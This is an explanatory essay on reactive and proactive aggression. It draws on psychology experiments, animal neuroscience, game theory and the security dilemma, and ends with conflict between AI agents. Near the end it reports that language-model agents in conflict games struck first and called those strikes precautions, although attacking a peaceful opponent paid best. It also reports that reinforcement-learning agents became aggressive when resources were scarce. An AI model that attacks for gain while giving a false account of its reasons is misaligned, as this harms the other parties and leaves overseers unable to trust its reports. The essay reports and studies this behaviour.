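The first player in the dice experiment could commit something close to proactive aggression, since taking points harms someone for gain without any provocation. Based on the average responses, retaliation would leave a player who chose to take six points with about 9.9, compared with 11.1 for one who took and gave nothing. If the second players had reacted as mildly as they did when dice determined the move, the taker would have ended up with 16.6. Someone who can pass off a theft as an accident therefore has more to gain from it.

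In the earlier run of the game, which supplied the odds for the dice, 27% of first players took something and only 7% took all six points. If they cared only about money and expected no punishment, they should all have taken six. Fear of retaliation may have held them back, but so may generosity or the hope of a reward, since first players who gave six points ended with about 12.6 on average. Removing the second player's chance to respond would help separate these motives.

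The claim that proactive aggression follows its payoffs therefore still depends mostly on correlations.

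## Are these two kinds of aggression, or mixed motives in most acts?

Anger and the pursuit of gain are different motives, but many aggressive acts involve both. Most aggressive children show some of each, and very few seem to be aggressive purely for gain. Acting on anger may even bring gains in the long run, since a person known to hit back can be worse off after each fight but still benefit overall if fewer people start fights with them. The best evidence for two separate systems comes from research on animals, but it is unclear how far this applies to people.

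### Goals and planning

The best-known case against the distinction is Bushman and Anderson's *Is it time to pull the plug on the hostile versus instrumental aggression dichotomy?* (2001), which uses the older names for reactive and proactive aggression. They accept that the distinction helped early theories and still partly applies to other animals, but argue that it no longer works as a description of two fundamentally different kinds of human aggression.

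One of their objections is that the old definitions tie each goal to a way of deciding, by assuming that people who want to hurt someone act automatically and people who want to gain something deliberate. Psychologists treat the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking as a separate distinction. If a researcher compares angry outbursts with planned thefts, any difference could come from the goal or from the planning.

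Revenge doesn't fit this pairing. Suppose Sam waits three weeks for a chance to trip the boy who bumped into him, and does it on the stairs when no teacher is around. He is responding to a perceived provocation, and his goal is hostile because he only wants to see the boy hurt, but he also planned the act carefully.

Many killings seem to combine anger with planning. According to *The Homicide Offender Motive Scale (HOMS)*, a 2025 review, killings over a wounded ego or a perceived betrayal are more likely to be premeditated than impulsive. Anderson and Bushman suggest in a 2002 review that anger can last long enough for planning because it keeps people's attention on the provocation and makes them remember it better, so they can get angry again whenever they think about it.

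Conversely, Anderson and Huesmann point out that people who often use aggression to get what they want can come to do it automatically. A man who has robbed people on the same street for ten years might see someone walking alone with a phone out and step forward before he has thought about it. He isn't angry and he wants the phone, so his goal is instrumental, but he hasn't deliberated. Anderson and Huesmann add that people can also take consequences into account automatically, so a fast act may still depend on what the person expects to gain or lose.

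Bushman and Anderson's other objection is that many acts have several motives. Leo might take the ball from a boy who laughed at him that morning. He wants the ball, he wants the boy to be upset, and he may want the others to see it. Anderson and Bushman deal with such cases by separating immediate goals from ultimate ones. Harm is an immediate goal of all aggression by definition. A robber's ultimate goal is typically profit, while the ultimate goal of someone who commits an assault is typically the harm itself. An act can have more than one ultimate goal, so Leo's shove doesn't have to belong to a single kind.

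The 2017 blog post *All aggression is instrumental* goes further, arguing that wanting to cause harm can't explain aggression because it is already part of the definition. On this view, someone who snaps at another person must want something else, such as to restore a damaged reputation.

Many outbursts are a means to some other goal, but people can also want harm for its own sake. In the dice experiment, people who would play only once gave up points to make someone who had deliberately taken points lose more. A desire to see the taker lose, rather than a desire for points, explains that choice.

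### Murder, manslaughter and the four types

Criminal law has long made a similar distinction. A killing with malice is murder, but a killing in the heat of passion, after serious provocation, may count as manslaughter. Reid Fontaine examined this parallel in a 2007 reply to Bushman and Anderson. The law shows that a distinction can be useful even though many cases are hard to classify.

However, the legal distinction doesn't match the psychological one. A man who goes home after an insult and comes back a week later with a gun will usually lose the defence of provocation, because he has had time to cool down. The law therefore groups planned revenge with murder for gain. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help explain what would have stopped the man. Learning that he had misheard the insult might have calmed him, but that kind of correction would make no difference to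 a contract killer.

Another reply is to keep both distinctions and cross them. Howard (2015), in *Personality disorders and violence*, asks whether an act is impulsive or controlled, and separately whether the person is reacting to something unpleasant or seeking something pleasant. This gives four types. *To troll or not to troll*, a study of young adults' behaviour on social media, lists the names that Runions and colleagues gave them:

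| | Impulsive | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to something unpleasant | Rage: Sam shoves the boy who bumped into him | Revenge: Sam trips him three weeks later |
| Seeking something pleasant | Recreation: a child hits someone for fun, on a whim | Reward: Leo works out how to get the ball |

This gives revenge a clear place. The habitual robber fits less well, because Howard describes the impulsive, pleasure-seeking type as enjoying other people's suffering, and the robber only wants a phone. Acts with mixed motives are also still hard to classify, because Leo's shove at the boy who laughed at him belongs in both rows.

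Anderson and Huesmann prefer to drop the types and rate each act on four scales: how angry the person is, how automatic the act is, how far the ultimate goal is harm rather than personal benefit, and how much the person considered the consequences. Sam's revenge would score high on anger, harm and consideration of consequences, and low on automaticity. The robber would score high only on automaticity.

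Ratings like these describe mixed cases better, but they make the standard account harder to state, because hostile attribution could be linked to anger, to wanting to harm or to acting automatically. Most studies of hostile attribution measured reactive aggression with a single score that combines all three, so they can't show which of them it is linked to.

### How many children are purely proactive?

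Even if single acts often have mixed motives, some children might be mainly reactive and others mainly proactive. Researchers have looked for such children with statistical methods that group people with similar combinations of scores.

Lohbeck (2022), in *Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Children and Adolescents*, did this with 1,468 German pupils aged 9 to 18. They fell into three groups that differed in how much of both kinds of aggression they reported, and no group was high in proactive aggression only. Lohbeck also summarises several earlier studies, and none that grouped young people by their reactive and proactive scores found a purely proactive group either. The first three rows of the table come from that summary, and the last three come from a later study that used a different questionnaire and included only children who showed some aggression.

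| Sample | Low in both | Mainly reactive | Both kinds | Mainly proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 587 adolescents aged 12 to 20 | 38% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| 301 Greek early adolescents | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| 1,420 children, followed for six school years | 77% | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Aggressive schoolchildren aged 10 to 13 | – | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| Boys aged 8 to 13 with serious behaviour problems | – | 56% | 34% | 10% |
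| Children aged 6 to 8 with serious behaviour problems | – | 62% | 22% | 16% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaires. On the usual ones, a child who hits a lot tends to score high on both kinds of aggression. In the last three samples, as in the study of bullies and bully-victims, teachers rated why children were aggressive separately from how often. Among the schoolchildren, scores for the two motives were almost uncorrelated.

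But children in the "mainly proactive" group could still have reactive motives. They qualified if their proactive motives scored more than 1.5 times as high as their reactive ones. A stricter version, in which these children had no reactive motives, fitted the data worse in all three samples.

Any cut-off will also put some children on each side of it, so finding a proactive group with other cut-offs too, as the researchers did, is weak evidence for two types. The groups would mean more if they differed in other ways, but mostly they didn't. Only 7 of 34 comparisons matched the predictions, including more bullying in the proactive group of schoolchildren and more victimisation in the reactive one. All seven relied on information from teachers or classmates, and none on information from parents or the children themselves.

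The seven did not include the two comparisons that matter most for the standard account, hostile attribution and approval of aggression. On a scale from 0 to 6, the mainly reactive schoolchildren averaged 2.85 for hostile attribution and the mainly proactive ones 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups approved of aggression almost equally (1.15 and 1.11). The questionnaire asked about dominating and intimidating others but not about taking things, so it may have missed children like Leo.

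Children also move between groups. In Lohbeck's study, 40 to 50% of those in the two more aggressive groups were in a different group six months later. That figure is uncertain because only 208 pupils took part the second time, but it suggests that many aggressive children don't belong to a fixed type.

### How a losing fight can pay

Anger and payoffs may not be separate motives, although the evidence so far rests on the assumption that they are. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that a known readiness to retaliate can protect people from exploitation, even if they lose more than they gain from each act of retaliation.

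Suppose that another boy can take Sam's snack on each of 20 school days. Losing the snack costs Sam 5. Fighting back costs him another 3 in bruises and tellings-off, and it never gets the snack back. On any single day, Sam does better to give in (−5) than to fight (−8). But suppose also that the boy gives up after four fights:

cost of never fighting = 20 × 5 = 100

cost of always fighting back = 4 × (5 + 3) = 32

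Fighting back saves Sam 68 over the 20 days, although he loses more in each fight than he would by giving in that day. He would still be better off fighting back if the boy took 12 fights to give up, but not if he took 13. Sam would also do better to give in if the boy fought so hard that each of the four fights lost Sam over 20 more than giving in that day.

Suppose the boy values the snack at 4 and a fight at −6. If Sam always fights back, stealing from him is worth 4 − 6 = −2. If Sam fights back only half the time, stealing is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and the boy carries on, so retaliation has to be reliable to deter him.

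Someone who weighs up each fight separately will find it hard to be reliable. On the last day, a fight can't prevent any later theft, so a calculating Sam would give in, and the boy would know it. A fight on the day before would then achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first day. Frank's answer is that emotions commit people to acts that a cool calculation would rule out. An angry Sam fights on the last day too, so the boy has reason to leave him alone. (Software could follow the same policy without any anger, which matters for retaliation by AI agents.)

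McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred those who harmed our ancestors. On their account, people keep track of how much others value their welfare. Someone who values your welfare half as much as their own would be willing to make you lose up to 2 units of welfare to gain 1 themselves. Deliberate harm shows that the other person places little value on your welfare, and retaliation gives them a reason to be more careful next time.

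This would explain why perceived intent matters so much to angry people. An accident isn't evidence of how much the other person values you, so there is nothing to correct. Hostile attribution would then be part of judging whether retaliation is worthwhile, not an alternative to thinking about payoffs.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) argue in *Formidability and the logic of human anger* that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment. An angry person can threaten to harm others or to stop helping them. If anger works this way, people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily.

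The results fit this prediction. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* reports that, among American students, stronger men were more prone to anger, had fought more and said they won more conflicts. Among women, attractiveness, but not strength, predicted proneness to anger. But strong men may have learned that getting angry works, as some aggressive boys seem to have learned that shoving works. This explanation also links anger to its benefits, but it doesn't require an evolved bargaining system.

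Being angry can also make people worse at bargaining. According to *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, people who show anger tend to win concessions, but people deliberately angered in its own experiment got worse results. Ideally, a bargainer would look angry while staying calm. Frank's argument suggests why people don't just do that, since anger would soon stop frightening people if anyone could fake it.

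McCullough and colleagues review evidence that the threat of retaliation deters people. In a 1977 experiment, undergraduate men wrote an essay, received harsh criticism of it and came back the next day to give the critic what they thought were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with the critic afterwards gave weaker shocks. Similarly, people offer about 40% of the money in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split, but give only about 28% when the other player can't.

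Retaliation seems to help mainly when it is selective. In laboratory negotiations of 250 rounds, pairs who punished in response to punishment rewarded each other more often, while pairs who punished regardless of what the other had done rewarded each other less. These are correlations, so pairs who got on well may have behaved differently from the start. In some other games, the cost of punishing wiped out everything that players gained from better cooperation. Two players who answer every hostile move with another can also get stuck retaliating, so that both lose every round.

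### Retaliation against strangers

People retaliate even against strangers they will never meet again, as participants did in the dice experiment and as drivers do on the road. So getting better treatment later can't be the only reason people retaliate.

In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players in groups could keep their money or put it into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool and divided it equally, so a player could profit by letting the others contribute. Players could also pay to punish one another. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could gain by teaching a low contributor to behave better. Players punished low contributors anyway, and contributions were higher when punishment was possible.

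Fehr and Gächter called this altruism, since the benefit goes to whoever meets the punished player next. McCullough and colleagues think it was revenge. In their view, anger evolved in small groups whose members met repeatedly, so it still drives people to retaliate in a laboratory where retaliation can't help them. They point out that altruistic players should stop punishing in the last round, when no future partner can benefit, but several studies found that players still punish in that round.

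In a later experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and Peter Matthews, players could also punish low contributors in other groups. About 90% never did. On average, players spent roughly ten cents on punishing outsiders and seven times as much on punishing members of their own group. They seem to have acted more from personal grievance than public spirit, although in other games people do pay to punish on a stranger's behalf.

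McCullough and colleagues' explanation is hard to test this way, however, because it can account for both outcomes. If retaliation benefits people, anger is serving its function, and if it doesn't, anger is misfiring. McCullough and colleagues say their theory doesn't predict an absence of revenge in one-time encounters, so retaliation against strangers can't confirm or refute their claim about evolution. But it does count against the simpler idea that angry people retaliate only because they expect that particular act to bring them better treatment.

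Changing who is watching is a better test, because retaliation has more deterrent value in front of an audience. In some experiments, victims retaliated more when others were watching, especially if the onlookers told them they looked weak. A 1982 study found that street arguments between men were twice as likely to turn violent when a third person was present. But bystanders may also encourage the violence or join in, and not every study finds that an audience increases punishment.

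Revenge should also be more common where people can't rely on the police. In St Louis, retaliatory killings were concentrated in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and almost absent from the least disadvantaged. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods may simply have more violence of every kind.

Even if anger evolved because it is useful, an angry person needn't be thinking about deterrence. *The dark sides of the brain*, a 2025 review of brain-imaging studies, notes that reactive aggression can relieve bad feelings and even be pleasant. Sam may fight because he is furious and feel better afterwards, while the benefit of fewer thieves comes weeks later. His motive is still different from Leo's. Telling him that this fight isn't worth it may have little effect, but a teacher who reliably stopped thefts would remove much of the need for his temper.

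### Separate circuits in the brain

The biological case for two kinds of aggression comes mainly from animals. A threatened cat arches its back, hisses and lashes out, whereas a hunting cat stalks quietly and shows few signs of arousal. The threatened cat's behaviour depends on the medial (inner) part of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and on part of the midbrain, while the hunting cat's depends on the lateral (outer) hypothalamus. In an interview for The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham said that in cats each kind inhibits the other.

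Wrangham argues in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018) that reactive and proactive aggression differ in their triggers, development and neural pathways. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both involve the same brain regions, but that the wiring between those regions is different. Breeders can also produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression, which would be difficult if the two were different amounts of the same thing.

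Wrangham thinks human evolution did something similar. People are like chimpanzees in their high level of proactive aggression, but closer to the gentler bonobos in how rarely they lash out. For example, hundreds of strangers can sit packed together on a plane without a fight, yet airports need elaborate security against planned attacks.

Biologists and psychologists may divide aggression differently, though. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham explains the decline of reactive aggression by starting from ancestors whose top males won rank by beating other males in single combat, and probably had more offspring as a result. Psychologists usually list status and dominance among the goals of proactive aggression. A biologist could therefore class a fight for rank as reactive, while a psychologist classed it as proactive.

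The neuroscientist James Blair links human reactive aggression to a threat-response circuit that runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the midbrain. In animals, a distant threat activates this circuit weakly and causes freezing, a closer one causes flight, and one too close to escape causes attack. Blair thinks proactive aggression uses the same systems as any other action people take to get something. On this view, only reactive aggression has a special circuit, and Leo's shove is more like reaching for a biscuit than like a cat attacking a mouse.

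Findings in other species are also not fully consistent. Dayu Lin and colleagues at NYU Langone traced premeditated aggression in mice to part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, which is in the inner region that the cat studies associate with rage. Lin said that using such findings to treat people was a distant possibility. In a review described by Medical Xpress (2020), Lin and Julieta Lischinsky report that the importance of particular circuits varies between species, and that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, regulates aggression more in primates than in rodents.

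Even if reactive and proactive aggression use separate brain circuits, a single human act could involve both. In cats, rage may suppress hunting, but a person can stay angry for weeks while planning revenge.

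## When does a belief about the other side's intent make attack the better choice?

Expecting an attack makes striking first the better choice for a person who would prefer peace but would lose far more by being caught unprepared. That person attacks out of fear. A person who attacks out of greed does better by attacking whatever the other side does, so expecting an attack doesn't change their choice. A person may also attack out of anger, to hurt someone who harmed them on purpose, without expecting any more trouble. A simple two-player game separates these three motives and shows that fear doesn't fit neatly into either reactive or proactive aggression.

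### Greed and fear

Suppose two players each decide whether to attack or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice. Each player has four possible payoffs:

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| I attack | T | P |
| I hold back | R | S |

Let p be the chance, in this player's estimate, that the other will attack. Attacking then beats holding back by

(1 − p) × (T − R) + p × (P − S)

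The first part is what the player gains or loses by attacking someone peaceful. The second is what the player saves by attacking someone who was going to attack anyway.

In the case of greed, T is higher than R and P is higher than S. Both parts are then positive, so attacking is better at every value of p. Leo does better by shoving the smaller boy with the ball whether he thinks the boy is spiteful or harmless, so hostile attribution makes no difference to his choice.

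If R is higher than T but P is still higher than S, the player prefers peace but doesn't want to be the only one holding back. This is fear, and attacking pays only when

p > (R − T) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. A player who estimates a 30% chance of being attacked should hold back, and one who estimates 40% should attack. If the true chance is only 20%, attacking gives the second player 2.8 on average, while holding back would give 3.2. Correcting that player's estimate would prevent the attack. If T rises from 3 to 5, attacking is the better choice whatever the chance of being attacked, so correcting the estimate no longer helps.

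Game theorists call the fear game the Stag Hunt or the Assurance Game. The greed game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, point out that people can attack in a Prisoner's Dilemma out of greed or fear, because attacking exploits a peaceful opponent and protects against a hostile one.

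In the game of Chicken, there is no protective reason to attack. T is still higher than R, but mutual attack is the worst outcome, so P is lower than S. With R = 4, T = 5, S = 2 and P = 0, attacking is the better choice only while p is below one third. For example, a robber who thinks the shopkeeper will shoot stays outside. So an aggressor who wants gain may care a great deal about what the other side will do, but expecting hostility makes an attack less likely.

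People don't simply maximise money in these games. *Cooperation in PD Games* reports an experiment with four Prisoner's Dilemmas, each played once. Someone who cared only about money would have made the same choice in all four, but measures of greed and fear calculated from the payoffs helped to predict what people chose.

### Anger

An angry person may pay to hurt someone, so money payoffs alone can't represent anger. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a model in which players give up money to help those who mean them well and to hurt those who mean them harm. Players in this model feel no gratitude toward someone who had no choice but to cooperate.

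Rabin's version of Chicken shows how this changes a decision. Suppose a player knows the other will attack. Backing down leaves the player with 0, and fighting back costs both players 2X, where X is the size of the stakes. A player who cared only about money would back down. In Rabin's formula, mistreatment makes backing down feel like a loss of 0.5, and fighting back cancels that feeling, so the player fights whenever 2X is less than 0.5. The exact cut-off means little because Rabin leaves the units open, but the formula predicts that people will fight back at a loss when the stakes are small and give in when they are large.

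Rabin's players respond to the move they expect from the other side. A simple way to extend the idea to a harm already done is to add one more term to the advantage of attacking:

(1 − p) × (T − R) + p × (P − S) + q × H

Here q is the player's estimate of the chance that the earlier harm was deliberate, and H is the value to the player of hurting the culprit if it was. With the payoffs from the fear example, a player who is certain that the other won't attack again loses 1 point by attacking. If H is 3, attacking is still the better choice once q exceeds one third.

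Anger therefore depends on a belief about the past, and fear on a belief about the future. Researchers have used "hostile attribution" for both beliefs. In tests with ambiguous provocations, they ask children why someone spilt the milk, which measures q. De Dreu and Gross define the bias in game terms as underestimating the chance that a rival will hold back, which is a mistake about p.

The two beliefs often go together, since a boy who bumps into Sam on purpose may well do it again. If Sam shoves him, he might be angry about the first bump or trying to prevent a second. Researchers who ask only whether Sam thought the bump was deliberate can't tell which.

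### Striking first without a provocation

Chipman (2017), in *The Value of Hope*, retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather leave without shooting, but whoever shoots first has the advantage. If either one shoots out of fear that the other will, the attack is pre-emptive.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) created a laboratory version in *Preemptive strike*. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither did, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button.

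Almost half of the players pressed the button to attack, though nobody could earn more by attacking a peaceful partner. When only one player in each pair had a working button, just 1 of 26 pressed it. A spiteful player who wanted to finish ahead of the partner could have attacked in either version, so fear of being attacked explains most of the attacks better than spite does. With only 26 people, the true rate of spiteful attacks could be as high as about 20%, still far below half.

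A follow-up, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), tested 176 students with smaller losses. Nir Halevy of Stanford used a similar game with dollars. In all three games, R is higher than T and P is higher than S, so each has a threshold. The table assumes that when both players attack, they are equally fast, which puts P halfway between T and S.

| Experiment | R | T | P | S | Attacking pays if p is above | Players who attacked |
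|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 950 yen | 500 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 700 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Halevy's game, control group | $3.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

Whether a player's fear justified attacking depended on how many other players shared that fear. In the 2013 game, a partner had an even chance of pressing the button to attack, so pressing was the better choice. It was worth 1,175 yen on average, compared with 1,000 for waiting. In the follow-up, waiting was better, at about 900 yen compared with about 860 for pressing.

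The threshold doesn't fully explain attack rates, which were very different in the follow-up and Halevy's game even though the threshold was the same. One possible reason is that victims lost half their money in the follow-up and five-sixths of it in Halevy's game. The wording may also have mattered, since the follow-up's instructions didn't use words like "attack", while Chipman describes Halevy's players pressing a big red "attack" button.

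None of these players faced an opponent who stood to gain by attacking. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game in which a player could wipe out the other's earnings and leave them unable to strike back. They found no pure nastiness among players, but a strong fear of it. People can therefore attack to guard against malice that hardly anyone has, and once enough of them do, others are right to expect an attack.

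The evidence on conflict between groups is mixed. *What makes people go to war* (Boehm, Rusch and Guererk, 2016) found that a potential threat led people to attack another group pre-emptively, and that removing the threat brought complete peace. But in the first experiment in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), people who faced a possible attack from another group felt intense fear and hope without becoming more likely to strike first.

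Expecting to be attacked, which can be a reason to attack first, is different from feeling frightened. Halevy had some players recall an emotional experience before the game. Those who felt frightened attacked 49% of the time, about the same as the control group, while those who felt hopeful attacked only 31% of the time. The memories were unrelated to the game, so a frightening one may not have made players expect an attack. In other experiments in the series, a higher risk of being attacked did lead to more pre-emptive strikes, as the threshold predicts. *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity* (Halevy, 2023) still lists pre-emptive strikes among the effects of fear.

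A pre-emptive attack resembles reactive aggression because it defends against a perceived threat. But the players in these games had not been provoked and had no reason to be angry with the strangers they attacked. Their attacks also resemble proactive aggression, because they were a means of keeping money. However, they depended on expecting hostility, which proactive aggression does not in the standard account.

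The speed of the decision doesn't settle the question either. *Aggression, fast and slow* argues that people attack by default in this kind of game and have to reason in order to hold back. In the 2013 experiment, almost everyone who pressed the button did so within the first second. But a pre-emptive strike has to come early, so players may have decided while reading the instructions.

### Attackers and defenders

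De Dreu and Gross separate greed from fear by assigning each motive to a different player. In their contest, an attacker and a defender each start with, say, 10 units and secretly decide how many to spend. If the attacker spends more, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. If the attacker spends 4 and the defender 3, the attacker ends up with 6 + 7 = 13 and the defender with nothing. If both spend 4, the attack fails and each keeps 6.

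In experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, attackers spent less often than defenders, but spent about as much when they did. Defenders survived about two-thirds of the contests.

In another experiment, 35 pairs played 40 rounds with the same partner. Attackers spent more when the defender had recently spent little, and those who followed this pattern most closely earned the most. Defenders spent more when recent attacks had been heavy. Both sides responded to what they expected from the other, but in opposite directions, which matches the attacker's Chicken payoffs and the defender's Stag Hunt payoffs.

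Attackers also took longer to decide, which fits the idea that attacking for gain is more deliberate. However, tiring mental tasks beforehand made attackers more aggressive and had no effect on defenders. If careful calculation led people to attack, tired attackers should have attacked less, so in this contest calculation seems to have kept some of them from attacking.

De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, report that attackers and defenders both spend too much. When each player has 10 units, neither should ever spend more than 6, but many do, and conflict destroys about 40% of the players' combined earnings. De Dreu and colleagues attribute this partly to mistaken beliefs, with attackers too hopeful of winning and defenders too pessimistic about the attacker's intentions.

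There is little direct evidence of that pessimism. De Dreu and Gross point to ideological disputes in which defenders of the status quo thought their challengers held more extreme views than they did, but this doesn't measure whether the defenders expected an attack. The defender in the contest also can't harm the attacker, so the contest shows how people protect themselves. The button game is better evidence of when they strike first.

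### The security dilemma

States can face a similar problem because no world government protects them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the dilemma: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other states' coasts. A neighbour that sees new warships may raise its estimate of p and build some of its own, which raises Britain's estimate in turn. Two states that both prefer peace can end up at war this way.

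Officials sometimes made this worse by overlooking the peaceful outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

Officials can also treat the other side's alarm as proof of guilt. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and suggested that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only mean that the Soviet Union was planning an attack, not that it was afraid.

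The opposite mistake is to treat a greedy opponent as a frightened one. Jervis argues that British leaders, partly because of how they understood the First World War, believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their conciliatory policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security, but Hitler wanted conquest, and the policy helped him.

Changing the payoffs can reduce fear even if neither side trusts the other. In the earlier example, raising S from 0 to 1.5 moves the threshold from one third to two thirds, because a surprise attack does less damage. Jervis makes the same point about states that can wait because they would survive a first strike. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

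Reassurance may not work if the two sides are unsure what the payoffs are. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) imagine two states that each get a slightly inaccurate reading of how much military technology favours a surprise attack. A state attacks if its reading indicates that attacking a peaceful neighbour is better than staying at peace. A state whose reading falls just short of that estimates a roughly even chance that its neighbour got a more alarming reading and will attack. If attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of being attacked is above one third, this state attacks too. A state with a slightly more reassuring reading then has the same reason to attack, and so on. This reasoning leads both states to attack, even if both readings clearly favour peace.

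In many versions of this model, letting the states talk first doesn't help. But the result depends on a long chain of guesses about what each side thinks the other thinks, and few people reason that far. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment on bargaining between a rising and a declining power, in which communication and a smaller shift in power each made attacks less likely.

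### Two tests for any agent

To find out which of these motives leads a person, a state or a machine to attack, a researcher can change the evidence about the other side's intent while keeping the payoffs the same, or change the payoffs while keeping that evidence the same. The evidence has to cover both the other side's next move and any earlier harm, because fear depends on p and anger on q.

The table shows three invented attackers, all with R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. The greedy attacker has T = 5 and sees a 20% chance that the other side will attack. The fearful one has T = 3 and sees a 70% chance. The angry one has T = 3, sees a 20% chance and is certain that an earlier harm was deliberate, with H = 3. Each number in the table is the advantage of attacking over holding back, so a negative number means the attacker should hold back.

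| Attacker | At the start | Learns that the other won't attack | Learns that the earlier harm was an accident | T falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Fearful | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Angry | 2.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, a credible promise of peace stops the fearful attacker, an explanation stops the angry one, and a smaller prize stops the greedy one. A large enough fall in T would stop all three, since fearful and angry attackers also respond to costs. The change in payoffs therefore has to be fairly small to separate the motives.

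News that an earlier harm was accidental may also make another attack seem less likely, so it can calm a fearful attacker as well as an angry one. Researchers can rule out fear by giving the other side no further chance to attack, as in the dice experiment, where the game ended after the second player's response. The version of the button game with only one working button removed the danger of attack without any earlier harm, so it tested fear separately from anger.

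An attacker may have more than one motive. Someone who is both greedy and angry will keep attacking after an apology if the prize is still there, and may keep attacking after the prize is gone if no one has apologized. Testing only an apology or only the removal of the prize could therefore make it look as if neither motive mattered, so the tests should also combine the two.

Asking attackers for their reasons is easier than running these tests but can't replace them, because someone who attacks for gain may call it self-defence. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), for instance, language-model agents often described first strikes as precautions, although their best possible outcome came from attacking an opponent who did nothing.

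## What drives attacks by AI agents in conflict games?

In conflict games, AI agents often attack before anyone has harmed them, and they attack more when the rules make peace less valuable. Greed and fear explain these attacks better than anger does. Language-model agents also retaliate when another player exploits them. But retaliating can benefit them in those games, so it is unclear whether they do it because they think the harm was deliberate.

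### Reasons to fight without anger

Theories of conflict between AI systems are based heavily on theories of war between states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen. War is costly and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war.

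For illustration, suppose the two countries both want a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to Strongland and 20 − 10 = 10 to Weakville. Any deal that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting.

One reason they might fight anyway is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by exaggerating them. If Weakville thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, it values war at 40 and won't accept less. Strongland won't accept less than 70, so no split of the 100 satisfies both. Strongland could insist that Weakville is wrong, but Weakville has little reason to believe it, because Strongland would say the same if it were bluffing.

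Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose most of the territory's value lies in the future, and Strongland's chance of winning will soon fall from 80% to 40%. War will then be worth only 30 to Strongland, so Weakville could make it accept a share of about 30. Weakville can promise not to, but nothing would enforce that promise once Weakville was stronger, so Strongland does better to fight now, while war is worth 70.

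A comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of a research agenda about AI conflict points out that commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have complete information and can divide the stakes. Powell (2006) argues that fights over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems. For example, two heirs could toss a coin for a throne if each trusted the other to accept losing.

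Jesse Clifton wrote that agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. Its aim is to find technical and political ways to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict, miscoordination and collusion as the three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Its seven risk factors include information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust.

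Neither of Fearon's mechanisms requires anger or an earlier harm. Strongland's war over its declining power is close to proactive aggression, since Weakville has done nothing to provoke it. But the war depends on what Strongland expects Weakville to do later, so it also partly resembles a pre-emptive attack.

Early experiments used much simpler agents than language models. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues used rewards to train agents in a game called Gathering, in which two players compete for resources. An agent could fire a beam at its rival, and a rival hit twice was removed from the game for a while. The agents became highly aggressive when resources were scarce or when being hit kept a rival out for longer. They were less aggressive when there was plenty for both. When training changed how often the agents fired, it almost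 always made them fire more.

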